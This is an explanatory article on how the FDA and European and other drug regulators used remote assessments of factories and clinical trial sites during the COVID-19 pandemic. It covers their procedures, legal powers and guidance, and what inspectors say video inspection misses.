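# Remote regulatory assessments by drug regulators during the COVID-19 pandemic

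## What drug inspections are for and what stopped in March 2020

Remote regulatory assessments are examinations of drug factories, laboratories and clinical trial sites that regulators carry out without visiting them. The term comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The European Medicines Agency (EMA), the European Union's drug regulator, uses the term distant assessment for much the same thing. Both agencies came to rely on these assessments in 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic stopped most travel and inspectors had to use documents, video and online interviews instead.

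### What inspectors examine

A drug company is responsible for the quality of its own products. Inspectors check that the company has a working system for keeping that quality consistent, as the FDA (2021) explained in its *Resiliency Roadmap for FDA Inspectional Oversight*. The standard for factories is good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules for making medicines to a consistent quality. Under US law, a drug counts as adulterated when the methods, facilities or controls used to make it fall short of GMP, as the FDA (2026) notes in draft guidance for manufacturers. A factory can therefore break the law even if every tablet it ships would pass a laboratory test, so a regulator cannot replace an inspection by buying and testing tablets. Denigan-Macauley (2021) made this point to Congress on behalf of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, in *FDA's Future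 Inspection Plans Need to Address Issues Presented by COVID-19 Backlog*.

On a routine visit, FDA investigators (its inspectors) look at the systems a factory uses for all its drugs. GAO's *FDA Should Take Additional Steps to Improve Its Foreign Inspection Program* (2022) lists six: materials, quality control, production, facilities and equipment, packaging and labeling, and laboratory controls. Failures in these systems can seriously harm patients. In December 2022, the FDA began investigating an outbreak of antibiotic-resistant infections from contaminated eye drops, in which some patients lost their sight and some died. Investigators who went to the factory found, among other faults, that it had not followed procedures for keeping microbes out, according to GAO's *FDA Should Implement Strategies to Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024).

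Clinical trials have their own rules, good clinical practice (GCP), meant to protect participants and keep the data reliable. An FDA inspection of a trial site usually covers one physician and one study, not the whole hospital. According to GAO's *FDA Should Evaluate Its Efforts to Recruit and Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024), the FDA investigator reads enrollment and consent documents, checks patients' records for accuracy and completeness, and talks with the physician and staff to learn whether they followed the protocol, the study's written plan. One physician received a warning letter for enrolling ineligible patients and giving doses off schedule.

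The FDA mostly chooses which trial sites to inspect from the applications that companies submit, so the research is generally over by the time an inspector visits. There is little left to observe, and most of the evidence is in files and people's memories. In a factory, the inspector may be able to watch the production line running. It therefore seems that trial inspections should suffer less from being done remotely.

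Bioequivalence studies are the third kind of work that inspectors check. A company that wants to sell a generic drug normally gives it to a small number of volunteers, rather than repeating the original trials, and shows that it reaches the bloodstream at the same rate and in the same amount as the brand-name product. The company may run the study itself or hire a contract research organization to run it. These measurements are nearly all the clinical evidence for the generic, and investigators visit the site to check whether the protocol and records support them. They have fewer requirements to enforce there than at an ordinary trial site. GAO found that the regulations for bioequivalence studies lack some basic requirements, such as keeping records and following the protocol, which limits the FDA's ability to cite serious faults. The agency had started revising those regulations by February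 2024.

### Why the FDA visits when it does

A pre-approval inspection comes before the FDA lets a new brand-name or generic drug onto the market. Investigators check that the manufacturing data in the application are accurate and authentic, and that the factory can make the drug as the company has promised. The FDA may skip the visit if the factory recently did well in an inspection for a product at least as hard to make, and nothing since has raised concerns.

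Surveillance inspections cover drugs already on sale, and no particular complaint prompts them. In fiscal 2019 (October 2018 to September 2019), the FDA's catalog held about 4,200 factories, and the agency made about 1,700 inspections of all types. Because it cannot visit every factory, it uses a statistical model to rank them by the nature of the site, the risk of the products and the time since the last visit. Factories that it has never inspected, or has not inspected for five years, go on the list regardless of rank.

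The FDA conducts a for-cause inspection when it suspects a problem. A patient or doctor may have complained, the manufacturer may have reported a problem itself, or the FDA may want to check whether a company has fixed the problems an earlier inspection found.

A pre-approval inspector checks the factory against an application, while a surveillance inspector arrives without knowing what, if anything, is wrong. The FDA's rules reflect this difference. The agency can sometimes accept a review of records in place of a pre-approval inspection, but Denigan-Macauley testified that records alone can never replace a surveillance inspection.

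### Form FDA 483 and the three classifications

At the end of an inspection, investigators use Form FDA 483 to list any conditions they saw that, in their judgment, may violate the law. They give the form to the company's managers and discuss each item with them.

Investigators record on Form 483 only what they saw during the visit and leave out anything whose significance they doubt, according to the FDA's answers to common questions about the form. The site may therefore have other faults. The form is not a final finding, and the company may reply. A reply is optional, but the FDA recommends sending one within 15 business days and will not ordinarily delay a warning letter for one that comes later.

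The agency then weighs the form, the investigator's full report, the evidence from the site and any reply, and gives the inspection one of three classifications:

- **No action indicated:** investigators found nothing objectionable, or nothing that would justify going further.
- **Voluntary action indicated:** they found objectionable conditions, but the FDA leaves the company to correct them.
- **Official action indicated:** the faults are serious enough that FDA staff will recommend regulatory action.

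The investigator recommends a classification, which agency reviewers can raise or lower. Only 3 percent of clinical research inspections from fiscal 2012 through 2020 received the most serious one. Investigators told GAO they were frustrated that problems they had identified, such as failures to follow the protocol, did not lead to harsher results. Some worrying conduct also breaks no rule. A physician can apply a vague protocol inconsistently and still comply with it, so the inspection gets a clean result on that point even though a reviewer may decide to throw out the data. Classifications therefore understate what inspectors found.

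In the European Union, national authorities carry out inspections, and the EMA coordinates those related to EU-wide approvals. The FDA has agreements with 27 of these European regulators, and a separate one with the United Kingdom, that allow each side to rely on the other's inspections. When its own inspectors stopped travelling, the FDA extended this arrangement to inspections that European regulators carried out outside Europe. By January 2021, it was willing to accept those inspections from 19 of these 28 regulators in place of its own.

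### The halt

The FDA stopped inspecting in China in February 2020, while the outbreak was still mostly confined to that country. On March 10, the agency canceled all foreign travel by its officials and postponed most foreign inspections (Mezher, 2020, *Coronavirus Prompts FDA to Cancel Travel, Postpone Inspections and Meetings*). It stopped routine domestic inspections a week later, citing the health of its staff and of the state inspectors it hires, as well as "industry concerns about visitors" (Brennan, 2020, *FDA Halts Domestic Surveillance Inspections*).

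The FDA stopped routine surveillance inspections and continued only those it judged "mission-critical", which it decided case by case. An inspection might qualify because the product treated a serious disease and had no substitute, or because the FDA had already designated it a breakthrough therapy. Recalls, reports of serious harm and needs arising from the pandemic, such as drug shortages, also counted.

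From the halt to the end of fiscal 2020, the FDA inspected three foreign drug factories, one each in Canada, Germany and India. In the same months of each of the two previous years, it had made more than 600 foreign inspections. It made 52 inspections within the United States, compared with about 400 in earlier years, according to Crowell & Moring's *GAO Calls on FDA to Prepare to Resume Inspections of Drug Manufacturers* (2021), a law firm's summary of the auditors' findings. The monthly figures in Denigan-Macauley's testimony show an abrupt stop, though those for March 2020 include visits from before the halt.

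| Month | Foreign, 2019 | Foreign, 2020 | Domestic, 2019 | Domestic, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 79 | 20 | 68 | 50 |
| April | 57 | 1 | 64 | 3 |
| May | 81 | 0 | 55 | 3 |
| June | 66 | 0 | 47 | 2 |
| July | 101 | 1 | 35 | 6 |
| August | 101 | 0 | 65 | 18 |
| September | 155 | 0 | 48 | 18 |

Clinical research inspections fell less steeply, from 891 in fiscal 2019 to 541 in fiscal 2020 and 477 the year after.

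The FDA missed more than 1,000 of the surveillance inspections of drug factories it had planned for fiscal 2020, and the backlog could displace other inspections. Factories that the agency had never inspected, or had not inspected for five years, made up 30 percent of its priority list for fiscal 2020 and 49 percent for 2021. GAO estimated that their share would reach 73 percent in 2022 if the FDA inspected none of them in the meantime, leaving only about a quarter of the list for the other factories that the risk model ranked highest.

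The pandemic disrupted approvals less, partly because the FDA could use remote tools for some of them. In the first year or so of the pandemic, the agency received over 13,500 applications for all kinds of medical products and judged that about 600 needed an inspection or equivalent check. By March 2021, an estimated 68 were waiting only because that check had not been done.

### The return to travel

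The FDA resumed inspections in stages. In July 2020 it restarted some domestic inspections, using infection trends to decide where they were safe. On December 3, 2020, conditions allowed routine surveillance inspections in only 49 US counties, and the other 3,000 or more were limited to mission-critical work. Domestic surveillance inspections returned to "standard operational levels" on July 1, 2021, according to a November update to the agency's roadmap (FDA, 2021). The Omicron variant interrupted them again that winter. *FDA to resume routine domestic surveillance inspections next week* (Mezher, 2022) cites an agency spokesperson who gave February 7, 2022, as the restart date.

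Foreign inspections took longer to resume. Staff at the FDA's China office began inspecting again in October 2020, and the India office followed in January 2021, but GAO counted only 18 foreign drug inspections between October 2020 and April 2021. The FDA then planned a wider restart for February 2022 but postponed it because of Omicron. Bloomberg Law's *Quality Concerns to Resurface as FDA Resumes Foreign Inspections* (2022) gave April as the new target. GAO dates the general return to in-person inspection to March 2022, about two years after the disruption began.

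The number of inspections has recovered more slowly than investigators' ability to travel. In fiscal 2023, the FDA made 621 foreign and 444 domestic drug inspections, 36 percent fewer in total than in fiscal 2019, in part because it had too few investigators. In August 2025, the generic-drug industry's association still said that inspections had not returned to their pre-pandemic level (Moser, 2025, *Generic Industry Looking For Expanded Inspections As US FDA Rehires Staff*).

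### Detection rate

Missed visits would matter less if remote review found the same faults. The measure for judging this is the detection rate, the share of a site's faults that a review method finds. Suppose a factory has ten faults. If an inspector on site finds eight and a colleague working from documents and video finds four, their detection rates are 80 and 40 percent.

In a real inspection, nobody knows the true number of faults. A Form 483 doesn't include it, because investigators list only what they saw and thought significant. A practical alternative is to measure what share of the faults a visit would find are also found by remote review. In the example, that share is half, provided the inspector's eight faults include all four that the colleague found. If the inspector missed one of those four, the share drops to three in eight, even though the remote review found a fault that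 the visit did not.

How well a remote review can replace an inspection also depends on whether the inspection is announced, since a remote review could match an announced inspection but still fall well short of a surprise one. Before the pandemic, FDA investigators arrived unannounced at almost all domestic factories. Investigators who flew from the United States to foreign factories generally gave about 12 weeks' notice and often relied on translators the factory supplied. Several investigators told GAO that advance notice made it harder to see how a factory runs from day to day. During the pandemic, the FDA announced all its inspections in advance, both domestic and foreign.

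## How the FDA and European regulators assessed sites remotely

The law firm Ropes & Gray noted in 2025 that a regulator has to announce a remote assessment in advance. Staff at the site must send the documents, hold the camera and join the calls, so the assessment cannot be a surprise. Regulators' procedures mostly cover how to get documents, pictures and answers from a site that has had time to prepare.

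Regulators in the United States and Europe follow similar steps in remote assessments because both adapted their existing inspection procedures, but the legal consequences differ. In the United States, a remote assessment does not legally count as an inspection, and a site may refuse the live parts. In the European Union, a factory can receive the same kind of certificate after a remote assessment as after a visit, with a label showing how the authority reached its decision.

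### An FDA assessment, step by step

The FDA's Office of Study Integrity and Surveillance, which checks bioequivalence studies, began assessing sites remotely in June 2020. In *Remote Regulatory Assessments (RRAs)*, Ou (2024), a scientist at the office, compared its remote procedure with its ordinary inspection.

| Stage | Remote assessment | On-site inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The FDA writes to ask whether the site will take part | Investigators show their credentials and, at US sites, hand over Form FDA 482, the notice of inspection |
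| Documents | The site uploads them to an FDA file-sharing service before the first meeting | Investigators ask for them on arrival |
| Opening meeting | Video call | In person |
| Tour | Staff show the laboratories, sample storage, archives and server room by video | Investigators walk through the same areas |
| Daily meetings | FDA staff raise questions about the data and the study by video | The same, in person |
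| Closing meeting | Written observations, but no Form FDA 483 | Form FDA 483, if there is anything to list |
| Report | A report on the remote assessment | An establishment inspection report |

The order of work differs most at the second stage. FDA staff read the records before the opening call, according to the office's introductory slides for sites, *Remote Regulatory Assessment* (2024). The live part then usually takes a week, depending on how complex the data are, what the reviewers find and when the site's staff are free. The office does not allow anyone to record the meetings. A site that has not received its report after six months should request it by email.

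The FDA's *Remote Interactive Evaluations of Drug Manufacturing and Bioresearch Monitoring Facilities* (2021) describes a similar sequence for drug factories, with more attention to camera work. Once a factory agrees, the FDA holds a short planning call about scope, schedule, translation and time zones, and asks it to check that the internet signal is strong enough throughout the building. The agency runs the calls on its own platforms for security. It cannot lend equipment, so how well investigators can see depends on the factory's own cameras.

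The FDA expects the factory to be operating, as far as possible, while investigators watch. They may want to see how workers handle sterile products, clean equipment, weigh ingredients, or take and test samples. When a company is seeking approval for a biologic, a drug made from living cells or organisms, the FDA usually expects live video of the manufacturing steps described in the application. In other cases it may accept a recording. A recording is weaker evidence because the company decides what to film and the investigator cannot ask to see anything else during filming. If the video is not good enough, the FDA can end the session and inspect in person or use another tool.

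Investigators can use screen sharing to watch someone at the site search a database, rather than sitting beside the employee at a computer. Alternatively, the site may give investigators read-only access to search the database themselves. Factories that still keep paper records should scan them into searchable files.

At the closing meeting, the FDA presents a written list of conditions that may violate the law. The standard for including an item is almost the same as for Form 483, and the site gets the same 15 business days to reply if it wants the agency to consider its answer before acting. The public can request the list and the final report under the Freedom of Information Act, although the FDA may black out confidential parts. The agency can use what it learns to decide on an application, support a warning letter or choose when to visit.

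Ou gave two examples of findings from these assessments. At one site, staff kept reserve samples of the original drug in a refrigerator in the testing laboratory, although the rules required a separate area. The office used delivery and study records to account for all the drug the site had received, used and kept, and concluded that the data were reliable. In the other case, reviewers compared a study's original data with what the company had submitted. For 36 samples, about 1 percent of the data, the company had reported measurements as below the lowest concentration the test could reliably measure, when the original measurements were above it. The FDA asked for an explanation and accepted it.

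The FDA does not issue a Form 483 for a remote assessment alone. In 2021 it planned to include remote observations in the form whenever the remote work supplemented a scheduled inspection. Under the FDA's *Conducting Remote Regulatory Assessments* (2025), investigators include a remote observation only after confirming it during the inspection.

### What a site must accept and what it may refuse

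Drug manufacturers must provide records that the FDA requests under section 704(a)(4) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA can make a request before an inspection or instead of one, and it can ask for any records that its investigators could inspect on site. It uses Form FDA 4003 to describe the records and give the reason for requesting them. The request might cover batch records, test results, equipment records and a summary of everything that went wrong in production and how the factory investigated it.

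The law requires a site to respond within a reasonable time but sets no fixed deadline. The FDA may ask for an answer within 15 calendar days, or 30 if the records need translating, and can set a shorter period when a decision on an application is due. A company that refuses may be breaking the law. In 2021 the agency warned that it could also treat an uncooperative manufacturer's drugs as adulterated.

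Until late 2022, the FDA's power to request records under section 704(a)(4) did not cover clinical research. A hospital running a trial, or a contract laboratory measuring blood samples for a generic drug study, could refuse a request without violating that section, though it still had to admit inspectors. The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of December 2022 extended records requests to medical device makers and to all sites in the FDA's bioresearch monitoring program, which covers clinical trials and bioequivalence studies.

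Live video remained voluntary for all sites. Before a voluntary assessment starts, the FDA explains its purpose and scope, tells the site that it may refuse, and obtains consent, preferably in writing. The site can withdraw partway through. The agency promises not to take enforcement action solely because a site declined, and it does not treat declining as refusing an inspection. It may then schedule an inspection, which the site cannot refuse.

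That threat was weak while investigators were not travelling, so refusing a remote assessment mattered mainly to companies waiting for a decision. The FDA pointed out in 2021 that declining could delay a ruling on a pending application, which gave a company with a new drug to sell a strong reason to agree. A factory whose drugs were already on the market had less to lose, since it could keep selling them while its next surveillance inspection was postponed. Because remote assessments required consent, the FDA had the least leverage in surveillance, where records alone cannot replace a visit.

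The FDA does not accept requests from companies for a remote assessment. It explained in 2021 that the decision to conduct one depends on information that companies may not have, and that running a request system would burden everyone involved.

The FDA also avoided using video for sites it had serious doubts about. For sites tied to an application, and for clinical research, it planned remote evaluations only if no concerns about data integrity (whether records are complete and genuine) called for an inspection. Remote checks on an approved drug's manufacturing also required an acceptable inspection history. After a warning letter, the FDA would usually still visit in person to confirm that the company had fixed the faults. These precautions were sensible, but they complicate any comparison of results. If remote assessments found fewer faults than inspections did, one reason could be that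 the FDA had sent its investigators to the worse sites.

### How the FDA's rules developed

For the first year of the pandemic, the FDA relied mainly on records requests and on inspections by foreign regulators. Despite the early start at its bioequivalence office, the agency as a whole "had not embraced real-time video assessments", according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Announces Remote Interactive Evaluations* (2021). It changed course on April 14, 2021, when it issued guidance on remote interactive evaluations. Mezher's *FDA issues long-awaited pandemic remote inspections guidance* (2021) notes that this came more than a year after most on-site inspections had stopped. Because of the emergency, the FDA put the policy into effect at once and invited comments afterwards.

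The April guidance covered all types of drug inspection, from pre-approval to surveillance, but only during the public health emergency. For drug factories, the FDA generally intended to request records before holding the live video session. A manufacturer that agreed to video would already have handed over its documents, as the law required.

In July 2022 the FDA published a draft of a broader policy that was not tied to the pandemic and covered the other products it regulates as well as drugs. The law passed that December required the agency to explain when it would demand records, how companies should respond, and how it would judge whether a response was adequate and on time. The FDA revised its draft accordingly and published the second version in January 2024.

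The FDA's pandemic guidance was due to lapse on November 7, 2023. In October, the agency issued draft guidance on interactive evaluations of drug and research sites to replace it. When the FDA completed its broader policy in June 2025, it still cited that replacement as a draft.

The FDA published the final version of *Conducting Remote Regulatory Assessments* on June 26, 2025. In the Federal Register notice, the agency listed its main changes since the second draft. It distinguished more clearly between mandatory and voluntary requests and committed to telling each site which kind it was receiving. It also explained how it would obtain consent and when its staff might look at a company's live data, and it responded to concerns about confidentiality.

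Under this policy the FDA can propose a remote assessment whenever it thinks one would help. It might do so because of travel restrictions, for example, or to prepare for an inspection, follow up a consumer's complaint, check that a factory has corrected a fault or support the review of an application. The FDA justified keeping the tool by saying that remote assessments had exposed deficient practices, helped it approve products on time and led to regulatory action. It gave no figures for how many faults the assessments found or missed.

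The June 2025 guidance remains the FDA's policy in late 2026. Like all such guidance, it is not binding, and the duty to hand over records comes from the statute. According to Ropes & Gray, commenters asked the FDA to publish information about its use of remote assessments, but the final text includes no plan to do so. As of mid-2025, the agency published extensive data on inspections but nothing comparable on remote assessments.

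The firm was unsure how much the FDA would use remote assessments abroad. In 2025 the agency announced plans for more unannounced inspections of foreign factories, which reduce the need for video. But remote assessments could help the agency check more foreign sites, and they require fewer of the staff who arrange travel, some of whom had been placed on leave that year.

### Distant assessments in Europe

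An EU authority issues a GMP certificate when it finds a factory in compliance. Early in the pandemic, the European Commission, the EMA and the heads of the national agencies changed their rules so that the halt in travel would not interrupt the supply of medicines. The EMA's *Update to guidance on regulatory expectations in the context of COVID-19 pandemic* announced that authorities could verify compliance remotely. The authorities also extended certificates that would otherwise have expired.

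Authorities renewed this extension more than once. One renewal ran to the end of 2023, according to ECA Academy's *COVID-19 Flexibilities also to be terminated in the GMP/GDP Environment*, and the automatic extension stopped at the end of 2024, according to the summary of the inspectors' annual report in GMP Publishing's *EMA*. Many factories could therefore keep a valid certificate for years without any assessment. Remote assessments mattered more to new factories, which had no certificate to extend. The joint rules, quoted in ECA Academy's *Remote Release and Remote Audits*, allowed an authority to certify a new site after a remote assessment. The certificate had to state that it was based on a remote assessment, and an on-site inspection had to follow "when circumstances permit".

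The EMA published detailed instructions for inspectors in the autumn of 2020. It defined a distant assessment as one in which officials judge whether a site complies from documents and interviews, using communications technology, with no inspector physically present. ECA Academy's *EMA Distant Assessment Guidance* notes that authorities could use the method widely during a crisis, but that it was not meant to replace on-site inspections at other times. In *Distant Assessments, Audits, & Regulatory Guidance*, a report from the industry engineering society ISPE, Cuddy, an EMA speaker, described the method as suitable for any type of site or dosage form, and for checks before approval.

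The EMA's current rules are in the fourth and apparently latest version of its *Guidance related to GMP/GDP and PMF distant assessments* (June 2024). The EMA has relaxed its original position and now lets inspectors assess a site remotely even when they can travel, provided the site has a good record and does only limited work. Such sites include an importer that handles paperwork but no medicines, or a laboratory that runs only a few tests. Inspectors can also use remote assessments to confirm that a factory has made promised corrections.

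For complex sites, such as those making sterile or biotechnology products, remote assessment remains a last resort when travel is impossible. The EMA wants authorities to prioritize on-site visits to sites that neither European nor partner-country inspectors have ever visited. It also advises against assessing the same site remotely twice in a row.

A regulator considering a remote assessment contacts the site early to check whether its equipment is adequate. The site needs a secure way to send large files, a video link, and a way to show its computer systems, either by screen sharing or through read-only access. Smart glasses, mobile cameras or even drones can supply the pictures. Inspectors also have to consider time zones and whether they need a translator. The EMA prefers the site to host the video platform, whereas the FDA insisted in 2021 on using its own.

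The assessment follows the usual inspection plan and notice period. Site drawings help inspectors stay oriented when they see a building only through a camera. The EMA warns that a remote assessment can take longer than a visit. At the end of each day, inspectors may tell the site which documents they intend to read the next day, so that staff have time to scan them. This avoids delays, but it also lets the site review the documents overnight before inspectors see them.

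If the outcome is good, the authority issues a GMP certificate that gives the inspection type as "Distant Assessment", so anyone relying on it can see that nobody visited the site. The inspectors must state in their report whether and how they examined the physical parts of the site, but the certificate does not show what they saw on camera.

If inspectors find a critical deficiency at a new site, the authority puts the application on hold until someone can inspect in person. If they find one at an established site, the authority follows its normal process and may issue a statement of non-compliance without an in-person inspection.

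The EMA has relaxed its requirement for an on-site inspection after a remote assessment. In 2020 it wrote that one should follow when circumstances permitted. In the section of its 2024 guidance on planning the next inspection, it asks authorities only to consider one, and suggests that a remote assessment may be a reason to inspect sooner. This fits the newer policy of using remote assessments for low-risk sites in normal times, when an immediate visit would cancel any saving.

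The EMA is stricter about centers that collect blood plasma for making medicines. Its guidance on these covers new centers run by a company that already operates approved ones. Inspectors may obtain photographs of the rooms and equipment, but nobody may record video or audio. At the closing meeting, inspectors must tell the center that it still needs an on-site inspection.

### Remote inspections of clinical trials

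European authorities issued separate guidance for clinical trials in May 2020, and the EMA posted it on June 10. The agency called good clinical practice (GCP) inspections "indispensable" to its review of applications, according to *EMA issues guidance on remote GCP inspections* (Mezher, 2020). Authorities were to decide case by case whether to inspect a trial remotely. ECA Academy's *Remote GCP Inspections* explains that inspectors who concluded a remote inspection would not work had to say so promptly, so that the EMA and the scientists evaluating the drug could decide what to do next.

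Inspectors need access to a trial's electronic systems, and the people running the trial have to provide it, along with technical support. Inspectors also review audit trails, the logs that show who changed an entry and when. These let them check from any location whether someone altered a patient's results after they were recorded.

In January 2024 the EMA published *Guidance on Remote GCP Inspections During Public Health Threats* (2024), which covers a wider range of emergencies, including political conflicts, natural disasters and other major disruptions. Inspectors can use the procedure only when an emergency, such as a war or an earthquake, prevents them from visiting a site such as a hospital. For factories, the EMA has gone further and accepted distant assessments of some low-risk sites in ordinary times.

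### Why regulators disagree about the word "inspection"

The EMA calls a remote review of a clinical trial an inspection and a remote review of a factory an assessment. It also uses "remote inspection" in pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of side effects once a drug is on sale. European inspectors first agreed on a procedure for remote pharmacovigilance inspections in December 2012, according to the EMA's *Remote pharmacovigilance inspections of MAHs during a crisis situation* (2020). Mezher reported in *EMA revises remote pharmacovigilance inspections guide* (2020) that the EMA replaced "distant/virtual" with "remote" when it revised the document in 2020.

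Regulators from around the world compared their practices in a working group of the International Coalition of Medicines Regulatory Authorities (ICMRA), chaired by the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The group's paper, *Reflections on the regulatory experience of remote approaches* (2021), gives two reasons why regulators disagree about calling remote assessments "inspections". Some authorities avoid the word because of the limits inspectors met when working remotely. Others avoid it for partly or wholly legal reasons. The members agreed that remote work should not fully replace a program of on-site inspections.

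The FDA does not count a video assessment, however thorough, as an inspection, largely for legal reasons. Under US drug law, an inspection generally means that officers physically enter the site. In 2021 the agency added that a remote interactive evaluation did not count toward the risk-based inspections that the law requires it to make of drug factories, so a factory assessed by video was still due for one. The agency would use what it learned remotely to decide when to visit and how closely to look.

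The FDA makes an exception for food importers. Federal law requires them to verify their foreign suppliers and to send the FDA their verification records on request. The agency says that these requests function as inspections, and it lists any faults on a special version of Form 483. Complying with this rule consists largely of keeping the right records, so an investigator can check most of an importer's compliance by reading them. At a drug factory, an investigator may also want to compare the records with what happens on the production line.

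Japan uses the word "inspection" more broadly. Its regulators call a request for GMP documents an inspection, according to EFPIA, the European drug industry's trade association. The same request would be a remote regulatory assessment in the United States and possibly a distant assessment in Europe. Totals from different countries are therefore of little use unless regulators also report how the inspectors worked.

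The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme, a network of inspectorates known as PIC/S, has tried to get around the problem by sorting remote assessments according to how much live contact they involve. In guidance that took effect in January 2025, PIC/S (2025) distinguishes three types:

- **Fully interactive:** inspectors hold live meetings throughout, interview staff by video and watch a stream from the factory. They may check the site's location against satellite maps or GPS coordinates.
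- **Partially interactive:** inspectors mostly read documents and arrange calls when they have questions.
- **Desktop:** inspectors read documents and do not speak to the site at all.

PIC/S recommends that certificates state whether authorities worked remotely, on site or both. It also provides a table for judging whether a remote assessment is too risky. Signs of high risk include sterile handling of products, more than four years since the last visit, a new building, obstructive staff and a time difference of eight hours or more. Inspectors can sometimes reduce these risks through steps such as sending someone who already knows the site or testing the connection beforehand. If they cannot, PIC/S suggests considering another approach.

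Under the guidance, inspectorates may use a later on-site inspection to check how well a remote assessment worked, "if required". Making these checks routine would provide the evidence needed to estimate how many faults remote assessments miss.

### Hybrid inspections

In a hybrid inspection, the regulator does part of the work remotely and part on site. The ICMRA group described several arrangements, such as reading a factory's procedures remotely before visiting the production area, or visiting only to check what inspectors could not see clearly on video. PIC/S also counts as hybrid an inspection in which some members of the team are in the factory while others follow by video. The remote members may miss less if an inspector on site can open a cupboard or speak privately to a worker.

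The MHRA moved toward this model early. It first responded to the travel restrictions by postponing plant tours and using information from partner regulators, according to ECA Academy's *Travel Restrictions*. Citeline's *UK MHRA Relies On Remote Drug GMP Inspections* reported that the agency then built up a remote inspection program, drawing on experience from earlier virus outbreaks, and aimed to move to hybrid inspections in the long term. MHRA official David Churchward later discussed the approach at a meeting with industry. Pink Sheet's *How To Host Onsite Drug GMP Inspections Without Spreading The Coronavirus* predicted that the agency would keep it after travel resumed.

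Michael McGuinness, who heads the MHRA's laboratory inspections, said in the same 2024 session as Ou that his team inspected bioequivalence studies entirely from the office between October 2020 and June 2022. Since then it has combined remote and on-site inspection, depending on the site's record, whether the inspection is routine or prompted by a concern, and how well the site suits remote work. Inspectors analyze the laboratory's data with the MHRA's own software where they can, so that part of the job changes little when they travel.

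The EMA also allows hybrid inspections of factories, in which inspectors read the documents remotely and make a limited visit to look at the operations, buildings and equipment. They treat both parts as one inspection and write a single report. The certificate records an on-site inspection, with a remark that part of it was done remotely.

The FDA does not plan to run a remote assessment and an inspection of the same site at the same time, and it generally finishes the remote assessment before investigators arrive. This can still save time, because investigators have fewer records left to read on site. In an arrangement close to a hybrid, FDA staff may ask to watch by live video while state or foreign regulators inspect a site in person.

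## What inspectors say they could not see or ask from a distance

Inspectors began publishing accounts of remote work in 2021, about a year after travel stopped. The ICMRA working group completed the most detailed account that November. Officials from 13 countries, the EMA and the World Health Organization (WHO) contributed to the paper. The group's chair described it in the MHRA's *Global reflections on international inspection transformation* (2021) as a collective reflection rather than guidance. ICMRA warned that its members' experience was still limited and varied between countries and types of site.

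Inspectors know what they normally do on site, so they can explain which parts of the job a video call prevents and how a fault might then go unnoticed. They cannot say how often this happens, because an inspector who misses a damaged ceiling on video will not learn of it unless someone visits later, and none of these accounts includes results from follow-up visits.

### How far to trust the accounts

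Most of the FDA investigators GAO interviewed preferred to inspect in person. For its February 2024 report, GAO interviewed 15 of the roughly 100 investigators who inspect clinical research. Nine preferred on-site inspections, and none preferred remote assessments. For a November 2024 report, GAO interviewed 10 current and former investigators of drug factories. All 10 preferred to inspect in person except in limited circumstances, such as when helping to review an application from a factory with a good record. GAO chose both groups to cover a range of experience and cautioned that their views might not represent those of other investigators.

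Few of these people had much experience with live video. The clinical research investigators mostly described reading records and holding online meetings about them, and the FDA did only nine live evaluations of drug factories in three fiscal years. Their complaints are therefore mainly about working from documents that a site sends, and are weaker evidence on how a well-run video tour compares with a visit.

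Inspectors who have built careers on visiting sites may also overrate visits. But FDA investigators had a reason to prefer remote work, because it would have spared them some travel, and the agency found that the frequency and conditions of travel were among the main causes of investigators leaving. Their preference for visits is more believable because it went against their convenience, although they could still be wrong about how many more faults they find in person.

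British inspectors had more reason to speak well of remote work because they had built a large program around it. The MHRA had carried out more than 750 remote inspections of all kinds by March 2021. The official who reported that figure in the MHRA's *Inspectors grounded* (2021) called it a huge achievement, but conceded that remote inspections took longer than visits, did not suit sterile facilities and left inspectors unable to "dig around" to find out how well a site really complied. The same official chaired the ICMRA group, so this account is not fully independent of the group's.

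### What the camera leaves out

To look around a room by video, an inspector has to tell an employee where to point the camera, wait for the picture to settle and then ask for another angle. ICMRA found that this made simple checks "very inefficient", because cameras had a narrow field of view and limited resolution and focus. Its examples included looking at microbiology samples in an incubator and checking ceilings for damage.

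Pipework was even harder to inspect remotely. Inspectors of a water system look for dead legs, stretches of pipe where water can stand still and bacteria can grow. To find one, an inspector may have to follow a pipe through a crowded room and ask about particular joints. Over video, inspectors could not walk up and point to a part, so they had to describe it. ICMRA's members concluded that inspectors should preferably see such systems in person.

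When checks take longer, an inspector with a fixed number of days will make fewer of them, probably dropping the unplanned ones first, and can miss faults as a result. Inspectors can ask to see something every factory has, such as a ceiling, but they cannot ask about an object they don't know is there because the camera never showed it. Members of the ICMRA group who thought back to earlier visits wondered whether they would have missed important features of a site's design if they had seen it only on video.

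In testimony to Congress in December 2019, GAO described a chance find by an FDA investigator at a factory in India, who saw a live moth floating in raw material. The investigator pointed it out, but staff kept using the material. A batch record would probably not mention the moth, and an employee filming for a remote inspector could have pointed the camera elsewhere.

FDA officials told GAO that investigators working remotely see only what the site chooses to show them, so they cannot be sure they have a complete view. During an inspection, an investigator can walk over to a piece of equipment and look at it. GAO explained that the FDA can take regulatory action if the factory refuses to let the investigator photograph that equipment. It cannot do so if staff refuse to turn the camera toward the same equipment during a video tour, because the tour is voluntary.

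In some rooms the video failed altogether. ICMRA's members lost the signal in three kinds of places:

- instrument rooms, which may hold large numbers of machines for chemical analysis
- walk-in metal chambers, such as refrigerators and the rooms where companies store samples to see how a drug ages
- technical areas that house air-handling, water and steam equipment

FDA officials blamed connection problems on thick walls and interference from manufacturing equipment. In areas with a risk of explosion, staff could bring in only devices designed not to cause sparks. These gaps matter because a fault in an air or water system can affect everything a factory makes. Staff could film these areas and send the recording, but ICMRA's members accepted recordings only in exceptional circumstances, and not for high-risk activities where they needed to check whether the facility was suitable.

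Remote inspectors also missed smells and sounds. On site, an inspector may hear an alarm that staff are ignoring or a machine running badly, but a microphone held close to the guide's mouth may pick up neither. ICMRA also listed instrument noise in laboratories as an obstacle to working remotely.

### Questions and answers

Inspectors interview staff to learn whether they know and follow their own procedures. A worker who performs a task every day should be able to explain it without preparation. ICMRA found that staff interviewed remotely often had extra time before they answered, which made it harder for inspectors to tell what the staff knew. Inspectors also could not see everyone in the room, so someone off camera might be listening or deciding which answers to allow.

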